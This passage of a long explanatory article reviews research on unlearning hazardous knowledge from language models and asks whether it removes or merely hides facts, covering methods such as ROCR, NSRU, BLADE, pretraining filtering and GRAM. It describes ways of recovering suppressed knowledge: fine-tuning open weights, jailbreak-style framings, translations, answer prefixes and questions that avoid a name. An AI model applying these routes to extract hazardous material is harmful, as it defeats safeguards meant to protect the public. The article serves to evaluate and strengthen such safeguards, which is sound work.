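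Infobae reports the same argument from the study. A technique that truly erased the dangerous information might do poorly on today's tests, and a trained model may be unable to forget cybersecurity knowledge that the forget texts didn't cover. A WMDP score that stays low across formats may therefore mean the topic detector is reliable.

Models can also use the same neuron for unrelated facts, which makes it harder to remove only one of them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a companion paper by Shone and Dunlap (2026), describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting the neuron to weaken the first answer could weaken the second too. A topic detector avoids this problem because it leaves the neuron intact and intervenes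 only when the text is about computers.

### What came back

Shone and Dunlap also reversed small parts of the internal change. The models have about 460,000 neurons each, which matches Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. In several of the models, returning a few dozen neurons to their earlier state put some of the lost answers back in first place, 凤凰网 reports. Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

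Before they were restored, the neurons were probably interfering with knowledge stored elsewhere, so the experiment uncovered that knowledge instead of putting it back. For 15 of the 18 facts tested in the companion paper, removing a single fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to store the answers to many different cybersecurity questions.

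A related experiment tested the unlearning methods K-FADE and CUT. The correct answer came first on 32–47% of the questions after unlearning, and on 72–84% once the researchers had undone one part of the change. These percentages presumably cover only questions that the original models had got right, because models of this size usually score below 50% on the full cybersecurity test. If so, the K-FADE and CUT models were below the halfway mark before the repair, which puts them among the nine models outside the 14. At least some of those nine therefore still had most of the answers, so they can't all be counted as successful removals.

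Chatbot users can't recover the knowledge this way, because the experiments changed the model internally, which requires access to its weights. The experiments show that some knowledge remains, so a prompt could in principle recover it. But a disruption triggered by every mention of the topic might block every possible prompt.

### Ranking answers by plausibility

A sceptic could reply that the models ranked the right answers first without retaining the facts. For example, in the companion paper, interfering with the neurons that help the model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made it answer Borges instead of García Márquez. It had lost the fact but still linked the book to famous Latin American writers, so it could have chosen correctly if the options had been García Márquez, Dickens, Tolstoy and Proust.

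Full-answer scoring also favors names that are easy to complete, because it averages over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose an unlearned model is asked who wrote *Carrie* and gives "Stephen" and "Dean" the same probability of 1%. If it gives "King" a probability of 90% after "Stephen", and "Koontz" 80% after "Dean", Stephen King scores higher only because his surname is slightly easier to predict from his first name, which isn't evidence that the model still knows who wrote the book.

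The results from *Deep Ignorance* do not settle the objection. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, which was trained on almost none of the hazardous biology, scored 24.4% when they ranked full answers, so plausibility alone evidently gave it no advantage over guessing. But that figure covers a whole set of questions, while Shone and Dunlap counted only questions that the original model had answered correctly. These will include some that it got right because the correct answer sounded plausible, and a model that lacks the knowledge but favors plausible answers in the same way will get them right too.

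A simple bound shows how much this could matter. Let $a_u$ be a model's full-answer accuracy on the whole test and $a_0$ the original model's accuracy on the measure used to select the questions. Then

$$P(\text{correct answer first} \mid \text{original model was right}) \le \frac{a_u}{a_0}$$

with equality if the model is right only where the original was. Zephyr originally scored 44% on the cybersecurity questions with letters. A model that scored 25% on full answers could thus rank the correct answer first on up to 25/44, or 57%, of the questions Zephyr had known. If full-answer scoring selected the questions, the ceiling would probably be higher. On biology, it would be 24.4/36.3, or 67%, with the filtered and unfiltered models standing in for the ignorant and the original one.

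A model without the knowledge would reach these ceilings only if all its correct guesses were on questions the original model also got right. If its correct guesses were spread at random, it would rank the correct answer first only about 25% of the time. Guessing by plausibility would give a figure somewhere between the two, so a model slightly above half might be relying on plausibility, while one at 80% almost certainly isn't. The press reports don't give each model's share, so it's hard to say how many of the 14 models the objection applies to.

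One control would be to subtract how probable the answer is when the model hasn't seen the question:

$$d(a) = \log P(a \mid q) - \log P(a)$$

An answer that merely sounds familiar has a high probability either way, so the two terms largely cancel. This wouldn't remove the effect of clues in the question, such as the hint that the author is Latin American. To account for those clues, the evaluator would need to run the same questions on a model that had never been trained on the hazardous material.

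The recovery experiments are stronger evidence, but they aren't conclusive. If the disruption had damaged the model's ability to judge plausibility, repairing the disruption would restore that ability along with the facts. The experiments do show that most of what the original K-FADE and CUT models used to answer the questions is still there.

### Retraining on some of the forgotten facts

Work before Anthropic's study had also suggested that unlearning leaves facts in place. In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published a test meant to distinguish removing information from making it harder to reach. An attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asks it about other facts from the same collection, which nobody could infer from the first group.

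If unlearning has erased each fact separately, retraining a model on the date of one event won't restore the date of another. But if unlearning has put a single block in front of all the facts, retraining on a few may unblock the rest. After this retraining, the models' accuracy on the facts left out of it recovered to as much as 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 凤凰网.

*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the same work, describes how the four datasets prevent the first group of facts from revealing the second. In one, the two groups never come from the same subject. Another uses WMDP but leaves out questions that test skills and questions that repeat a fact. A third pairs random names with random years of birth, which the researchers first had to teach the models. The methods they tested include RMU and gradient difference.

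*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* says that the result "definitively proves" that the facts were not removed. That claim is slightly too strong for the multiple-choice data. Feng and colleagues found that training Phi-1.5 on some questions about invented authors raised its score on others, even though it had never learned the facts. Retraining could raise an unlearned model's score in the same way. The random birth years guard against this better, because a model can't work out a random number by practicing on tests.

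The size of the recovery also depends on the baseline, which is the score a model would get without the knowledge. Suppose a model scored 65% on a four-option test before unlearning and 57% after the retraining, which is 88% of its old score. It would have kept about 80% of its advantage over guessing, which scores 25% on average. If a model that had never learned the facts could score 40%, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model did on biology, the figure would be 68%. Most of the knowledge would have survived in either case. Running the same retraining on a model without the facts would show which baseline to use.

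The test shows that a model can retain knowledge that prompts don't reveal. Putting solved examples in the prompt resembles Deeb and Roger's retraining, since both show the model answers to related questions, but it leaves the weights unchanged and has a much weaker effect. When Jang and colleagues used other WMDP biology questions as examples, they recovered little knowledge from a model unlearned with RMU. That resistance to prompting might be enough for a company that keeps its model's weights private, but anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it.

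### Traces in the weights

Researchers can also look for a concept in the weights without prompting the model. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, using the fixed vectors $w_i$ that neurons add to the hidden state. Multiplying such a vector by the matrix that turns hidden states into token scores gives a list of the tokens the vector makes more probable. For a few vectors, the top tokens clearly relate to one concept, such as Harry Potter.

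Hong and colleagues collected several hundred of these concept vectors from two open models and tested how unlearning affected them. Existing methods hardly changed the vectors and mostly kept the models from using them. Damaging the vectors directly removed knowledge of the concept and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts, so such prompts had worked partly because unlearning left the vectors intact.

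An intact vector therefore suggests that the knowledge may remain, but a changed vector is only weak evidence that it is gone. Shone and Dunlap's figures suggest that a typical fact depends on dozens or hundreds of neurons, so other neurons may still supply it. The model may also relearn what it lost. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* cites an experiment in which models quickly relearned a deleted concept by reusing neurons with similar meanings.

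Why would training leave these traces behind? *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) offers an explanation based on small networks in which two features share the same direction. Suppose a network stores a single number $x$, which is positive when an input has attribute A and negative when it has attribute B. It reports them as

$$y_A = \max(0,\, x), \qquad y_B = \max(0,\, -x + b)$$

With $b = 0$, the network outputs both A and B correctly. A developer could stop it from outputting B by deleting $x$, but that would also stop it from outputting A. Lowering $b$ to −2 removes the output for B on ordinary inputs without affecting A, so training that rewards the network for keeping A will favor this change. The value of $x$ still differs between inputs with B and inputs without it.

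The example also suggests how a change of format could bring an answer back. An input that makes $x$ equal to −1 produces no report of B, but one that makes $x$ equal to −3 produces an output of 1. A prompt that calls up a suppressed fact more strongly than the training text did might similarly exceed the threshold. Real language models are far more complicated, so the analogy shows only that this is possible.

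For claims of recovery, *Hidden not Deleted* adds the condition that the recovered output must distinguish inputs with B from those without it. Making the suppressed output larger isn't enough, because raising $b$ far enough would make the network report B for every input. To meet this condition, a language model must give the right answer to each question, not just more answers on the topic.

### Knowledge in the hidden states

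The last kind of evidence comes from the hidden states that a model computes while it reads a prompt. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a mathematical case that these can keep what the output conceals. It divides the model into a backbone, which produces the hidden states $H$, and a decoder, which turns them into the output $Y$. $S$ stands for the sensitive content, such as the answer to a question about an invented author. Since the decoder works only from the hidden states, it can't add information about $S$:

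$$I(S; Y) \le I(S; H)$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The paper derives an upper bound on the left side, which can be very small if the decoder ignores $S$, and a lower bound on the right side, which stays above zero whatever the decoder does. Training that only makes the decoder ignore $S$ therefore leaves the knowledge in the backbone, which is a more formal description of late suppression.

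But mutual information can overstate what a model knows. The correct answer depends only on the question, so any hidden state that identifies the question also determines the answer. Someone with an answer key could tell from the hidden states that the question is about Stephen King's year of birth and look up 1947, even if the model had never heard of King. To show that the model itself supplies the answer, an evaluator has to train a probe on some questions, test it on others, and compare the result with a model that never learned the facts.

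Hidden states also depend on the prompt. Jang and colleagues' probes recovered little from the ELM model until irrelevant text came before the question. An evaluator who had probed the model with only the standard prompt would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Checking hidden states therefore doesn't replace testing several prompt formats, and the two methods work best together.

A general detector of suppressed knowledge would make this easier, but early results are mixed. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) looks for suppressed knowledge in the pattern of a model's activations. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of its activation scores fell after DPO for two concepts and rose for a third, so the score didn't consistently show DPO's effect. Prompts with solved examples changed the results by no more than 0.04 for any of the listed models. An automated search for adversarial text succeeded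 every time on the two listed NPO models and never on those unlearned with gradient ascent. It also never succeeded on the original model, which hadn't forgotten anything, so its success rate is a poor measure of how much a model still knows.

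## Other methods meant to hold across formats

Most of the methods tested so far lower the probability of particular texts, and their effect often weakens when answering a question requires different text. Other methods are meant to change something that every answer about a fact depends on, such as the model's representation of the subject, the components that retrieve the fact, or the data from which the model learned it.

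### Redirecting a name

Ye and colleagues designed rank-one concept redirection (ROCR) to overcome form-dependent bias. It makes the model treat one name as another, such as Stephen King as Donald Trump. ROCR builds on earlier findings that a language model collects information about a person at the last token of the name, where neurons add facts about them. If the model treats King as Trump at that point, it should retrieve the wrong facts whatever the format of the question.

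The method edits one layer in three steps. First, the developer runs five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model and records how strongly each neuron in the layer responds at the last token of the name. The average of these responses is a vector, $k_f$. Next, the developer runs sentences about Trump and computes the shift $R = h_t - h_f$, where $h_t$ and $h_f$ are the hidden states for Trump and King.

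The third step changes the matrix $W$, which turns the neurons' responses into a vector that the layer adds to the hidden state. The change should add $R$ when the responses match $k_f$ and nothing otherwise. To protect other knowledge, the developer records the neurons' responses to 100,000 Wikipedia entries and builds a projection $P$ onto the directions that those responses don't use. The solution that Ye and colleagues give simplifies to

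$$\Delta = \frac{R\, k_f^\top P}{1 + k_f^\top P k_f}$$

and the new matrix is $W + \Delta$. For an input with neuron responses $k$, the layer's output therefore changes by

$$\Delta k = \frac{k_f^\top P k}{1 + k_f^\top P k_f}\, R$$

The shift is nearly complete for King's name if $k_f^\top P k_f$ is large, and zero for an input that uses only protected directions. The protection is likely to be approximate in practice, because the large number of Wikipedia entries probably leaves few directions completely unused. The edit takes 21 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO, although each model first needs the pass through Wikipedia.

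The table shows how much ROCR lowered the probability of correct answers on ORT. As before, the extra drop corrects for damage to the retain set. "Best older method" gives the largest extra drop among gradient ascent, NPO, refusal tuning and DPO.

| | Open question | Fill-in-the-blank | Multiple choice | Letter by letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, drop | 71% | 60% | 24.5% | 29% |
| Llama3, extra drop | 70% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
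| Llama3, best older method | 43% | 41% | 14% | 13% |
| Mistral, drop | 59% | 45% | 19% | 22% |
| Mistral, extra drop | 56% | 41% | 17% | 25% |
| Mistral, best older method | 35% | 34% | 3% | 28% |

ROCR did better than every older method in seven of the eight comparisons, and no retain-set probability fell by more than 8%. It made forgetting stronger in all four formats, but not much more even across them. On Llama3, the correct answer still had an average probability of 54% on multiple-choice questions and 30% on letter-by-letter questions, compared with 13% on open questions. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing raises the multiple-choice drop to 38%, still well below the 60% drop for fill-in-the-blank questions about the same facts. The drop for open questions was about 2.5 times the drop for letter-by-letter questions, compared with 2.9 times under gradient ascent.

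The letter-by-letter result is surprising. A language model processes text from left to right, so if the instruction to spell out the answer comes after King's name, the hidden state at the name is identical in both versions of the question. The edit then makes the same change in both, yet the model keeps far more of its ability to spell out the answer. Some knowledge must reach the output by a route that the redirection doesn't block.

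The model's answers still reflect some of the original name. After redirection to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, the model called its subject "Stephen Cook". After redirection to Trump, it gave *The Art of the Deal* as the title of King's first novel. Such answers hide the facts about King but make false statements about a real person, which a developer may not want.

Ye and colleagues also tried redirecting the name to other targets. Famous people worked better than obscure ones, and random noise worked slightly worse than a real concept. Redirecting the name to a vector that triggers refusals sometimes worked better than the standard version, but the results varied more by format and were best on open questions. Refusal tuning also worked best on open questions, although it trains on questions and this variant edits the name directly.

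### Questions that leave out the name

ROCR's edit depends on the name, so a question such as "Where did the author of *Carrie* grow up?" could get around it. The model may work out that the author is King without producing the neuron responses in $k_f$ at any token. The overlap $k_f^\top P k$ would then be small, and so would the shift. "Who wrote *Carrie*?" is a simpler example, since the name appears only in the answer. King's pen name, Richard Bachman, would probably also get around the edit, and his name in another alphabet might too.

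Ye and colleagues' printed examples all name King, so they don't test this prediction. An evaluator could ask for each fact once with the name and once with a description, then compare how much accuracy drops after unlearning in each version. The test should use only facts that the original model gets right in both versions, since a model may fail to work out who the description refers to. If the unlearned model answers the described version correctly much more often than the named one, the edit has blocked access through the name and left the facts in place.

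The same dependence limits what ROCR can remove. Hazardous virology, for example, has no single name that appears in every question about it. A developer would need many redirections, and each would have to leave harmless uses of its term unaffected.

### Editing the components that look facts up

A developer can also change the components that attach facts to the name, without changing the name itself. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) choose which components to train using interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a model do.

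The paper compares two ways of choosing which components to train. One selects the components that most affect the model's output. The other selects the components of a known mechanism with recognisable intermediate steps, in this case the lookup table that retrieves facts about a subject. The difference matters because a component can have a large effect on the output without storing the fact. For example, it might copy a retrieved answer into the position where the model writes it. Training that component could stop the model from answering "author" to an open question while leaving the fact available for multiple-choice questions. Changing the lookup should affect both formats.

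Guo and colleagues tested this on a set of sports facts and on CounterFact, a collection of factual statements used to test edits to language models. They report that training the lookup components made unlearning more robust across input and output formats, made the facts harder to relearn, and caused fewer side effects than the baselines. This training also disrupted the knowledge inside the model more than any other method they tried.

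Moving the intervention from the output to the lookup improved robustness, which supports the idea that late suppression is a cause of form-dependent forgetting. But the improvement is relative to other methods, and ROCR beat its competitors in nearly every format while still leaving a large gap between formats. The facts in both datasets are also simple relations between a subject and an attribute. A virology question may draw on several facts and some reasoning, and it is less clear which components a developer should change to remove that capability.

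### A fixed replacement and protected directions

Null-Space Constrained Response-Specified Unlearning (NSRU), which appeared in June 2026, returns to training on question–answer pairs but limits how the training can change the model. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, another language model first writes a safe reply to each forget-set question. The reply explains why the question is off limits, declines to answer and offers a harmless topic. Training then raises the probability of this reply, lowers that of the original answer and preserves answers on the retain set.

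NSRU trains small added matrices, $A$ and $B$, and removes part of the input before it reaches them:

$$W'h = Wh + \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A P^{\perp} h$$

$h$ is the hidden state entering the layer, and $\alpha/r$ is a scaling factor. $P^{\perp}$ deletes the directions that are most active on retain-set examples, so the output of the new matrices doesn't depend on them. ROCR protects other knowledge in a similar way, but NSRU protects at most 128 directions in each part of the model it trains. The hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so roughly 97% or more of the directions remain available. The constraint seems to help, since retained answers matched their references less well without it, with a ROUGE score of 0.90 instead of 0.96.

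Without the loss that suppresses the original answer, the model learned the safe replies well, but its extraction strength fell only from 0.96 to 0.83. Extraction strength measures how much of the end of an answer the model can complete exactly when given the beginning. The model had therefore learned to decline while retaining most of the original answers, and a prompt that supplied the first few words could have brought them out. With the suppression loss, extraction strength fell to zero.

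The NSRU paper then tests the model on part of the ReLU suite, Joshi and colleagues' transformed TOFU questions. The table shows scores after forgetting 10 authors (5% of the data).

| Method | Fill-in-the-blank, forgotten | Odd one out, forgotten | Fill-in-the-blank, retained | Multiple choice, retained | Comprehension, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.33 | near 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
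| NPO | 0.0050 | 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| RMU | 0.0014 | 0.28 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| NSRU | 0.000014 | 0.21 | 0.088 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The fill-in-the-blank result is good evidence that the forgetting carries over from questions to unfinished sentences. With NSRU, the score for retained authors is about 6,000 times the score for forgotten ones, a gap that general damage to the model can't explain. With NPO, it is only about 3 times as high. The table has no row for the original model, so it isn't clear how much NSRU lowered the scores for retained authors.

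The odd-one-out column is much harder to interpret. The NSRU paper treats a low score as a sign of forgetting, but in Joshi and colleagues' design, successful unlearning should raise the score. By that standard, NSRU did worst. The model still scored 0.33 after gradient ascent had destroyed its ability to answer ordinary questions, so the format may be a poor measure of forgetting under either interpretation.

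The table also has a multiple-choice score for the retained authors but not for the forgotten authors. NSRU teaches the model to decline, as refusal tuning does, and refusal tuning barely worked on ORT in the multiple-choice format.

On WMDP, which is entirely multiple choice, NSRU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.6% to 27.3% in biology and from 44.7% to 27.7% in cybersecurity. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about a point or less. The comparison with other methods overstates NSRU's advantage. All five baselines, including RMU, lowered MMLU accuracy to between 23% and 28% in the biology test, but Li and colleagues' own version of RMU had lowered it by only one point on the same model.

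In Chinese, Spanish and Russian, accuracy on the biology questions stayed between 24.4% and 24.7%. On the cybersecurity questions, no translation exceeded the 27.2% accuracy in English. The original Zephyr-7B was not tested on the translated questions, so weak ability in these languages could explain some of the low scores. Jailbreak-style framings avoid this problem because they stay in English. The most effective of three raised cybersecurity accuracy to 29.5%. The unlearned model kept about 11% of the original model's advantage over guessing with the plain prompt and 23% with this framing. The increase is only 2.3 points and comes from the best of three framings, so some of it may be luck.

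### Making the answer uncertain

Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, offer no replacement answer. Their method, published in August 2026, trains the model to be unsure which token comes next in the forget set:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \max\bigl(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p_t)\bigr)$$

$H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at token $t$, which is highest when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. With $\tau = 0.7$, the loss for a token reaches zero once its entropy is 70% of the maximum, so tokens that the model has already forgotten no longer contribute to the loss. Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three ordinary training steps on the retain set to repair damage. It also penalises forgetting steps that raise the retain-set loss above a limit.

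BLADE's target of 70% of the maximum entropy makes a model far more uncertain than if it simply didn't know the facts. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that target is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens. Someone who had never heard of an author could still guess that the sentence "Her father worked as a" continues with one of a few dozen common jobs. Consistent with this, on TOFU, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had forgotten 20 authors gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.9%, compared with 11.6% for a retrained model. BLADE's summary score is higher when this probability is lower, and it comes to 0.80 for BLADE and 0.68 for the retrained model.

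Toufikuzzaman and colleagues tested rewording by measuring the model's probabilities on paraphrased and perturbed versions of the TOFU questions. They combined these with extraction strength and general usefulness in a single score. BLADE had the highest score on the 1-billion-parameter model for all three sizes of forget set. On a 3-billion-parameter model, it scored about the same as PDU, another method that limits damage to the retain set.

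This is weaker evidence about prompt formats than it seems. A method can lead on the combined score because it preserves general usefulness better, even if another method is more robust to rewording. In addition, TOFU's standard paraphrased and perturbed items change the answer rather than the question, and the perturbed answers are false. If BLADE's test uses those items, it shows that the model assigns low probabilities to several versions of an answer, but not what happens when a user rewords the question.

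BLADE's results on MUSE are more informative about formats, because BLADE trains on raw text in that benchmark, which also includes questions about the text. The table compares BLADE with a retrained model. Lower scores mean that less of the forgotten material remains.

| MUSE forget set | BLADE | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Books, continuing the text | 0% | 14.5% |
| Books, answering questions | 8.9% | 30.3% |
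| News, continuing the text | 21.1% | 20.4% |
| News, answering questions | 54.5% | 32.4% |

On the news articles, BLADE matched the retrained model at continuing the text it was trained to forget, but scored 22 points higher than that model when answering questions about the same articles. Testing only for memorised passages would have made the unlearning look almost perfect. There was no such gap on the books, so the method can carry over from prose to questions. The researchers suspect that the news articles are harder because their forget and retain sets are so similar.

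Training BLADE on the smaller TOFU model took 12.8 minutes, about twice as long as the slowest competitor, but needed only 12 gigabytes of memory, compared with 18 to 37 for the others. Fine-tuning the model on the forget set weakened its forgetting.

### Keeping the knowledge out

All of these methods have to find knowledge that is already in the model. If the model never learns it, there should be nothing for an unusual prompt to bring out. This is the main argument for filtering the pretraining data. When O'Brien and colleagues tested it, their strictly filtered model performed at chance with full-answer scoring but not on multiple choice.

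In the milder version of the filter, a small classifier checks whether some of the documents containing terms from the biothreat list are actually dangerous. The strict version skips this step. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% in a final stage that used more scientific text. In that final stage, the classifier would have kept almost half of what the strict filter removed, so much of the lost text was probably harmless. General abilities still showed no clear decline.

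Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but it only works if the developer trains the model from scratch. Each model in the study was trained on 550 billion tokens, and a company can't repeat that training for every new deletion request.

Even after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, the filtered models resisted learning the material better than models with circuit breaking did. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, as similar training had undone RMU, but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

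Filtering fails when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research abstracts and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but fine-tuning such a model and then showing it the abstract worked against every defence the researchers tried. Joshi and colleagues include a comprehension format because they think unlearning should preserve the ability to read an answer from a passage. But if a chatbot can search the web for hazardous material, its developer may want to remove that ability for such material.

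Filtering also suits facts better than attributes or behaviour. For example, no developer could filter out every text that reveals a person's gender. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that others had trained on data filtered to remove toxic text, and found that the filtering did not consistently make the models harder to turn toxic by fine-tuning.

### Removable modules

Filtering also withholds knowledge from every user, including virologists who have a good reason to ask. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that could serve both these virologists and other users with one training run. AE Studio, a software and research company, developed GRAM with Anthropic in 2026.

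GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into modules, one for each sensitive topic. On ordinary text, the model learns as usual. On virology text, the model can use everything it has learned to predict the next token, but training updates only the virology module and freezes the general weights. The developer can later delete the module from the public version and keep it for approved users. With four topics, each on or off, one training run yields 16 versions of the model.

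The researchers tested GRAM on children's stories sorted by topic, then on a realistic mixture of web text, code and scientific papers. The sensitive topics in the mixture were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the topic out of the training data, at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Deletion also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while a small amount of fine-tuning restored what an ordinary unlearning method had suppressed.

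However, the experiments measured only how well the models predicted the next token, so the claim that the removal holds across question formats depends on the argument that the knowledge went into the deleted module. Average prediction error could also hide exceptions. If the developer failed to label some virology text, a few facts from it might reach the general weights. They would hardly affect the average, even if a multiple-choice question could bring them out. Running O'Brien and colleagues' separate tests for multiple choice and full answers would be a natural next step. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and hasn't used GRAM in any of its Claude models.

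### Training on several formats of each fact

A simpler remedy would be to put each fact into the forget set as an open question, an unfinished sentence and a multiple-choice item. None of the experiments described so far isolates the effect of this. MPSelectTune trains on twelve prompt types, but all of them ask for the same two answers in the same order. DUET's gain from training on statements suggests that matching the test format helps, but it doesn't show whether training on several formats would help too.

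Adding formats also creates new ways to satisfy the training objective without forgetting. If training lowers the probability of the correct letter, the model may learn to avoid that letter while still knowing the answer. If the retain set contains only open questions, the model may become worse at multiple choice in general. Each format in the forget set therefore needs a counterpart in the retain set, which makes both datasets larger and means training on fewer other examples in the same time.

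A fair experiment would train three copies of a model to forget the same facts. The first would see one open question per fact, the second several rewordings of that question, and the third as many examples as the second, but in different formats. All three would train for the same number of steps, with retain-set examples in matching formats. The evaluator would then test them on a format none had seen, such as letter-by-letter answers. If the third copy forgot more than the second in the new format, with no more damage to the retain set, the variety of formats would be the likely reason.

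Ideally, someone other than a method's developers would choose the unseen format used to test it. Ye and colleagues tested ROCR on a benchmark they had built, and Nag and colleagues tested MPSelectTune on prompts built like its training prompts. NSRU's developers used another group's test suite but reported only some of the scores. Outside testers can find what developers miss, as Jang and colleagues did with ELM.
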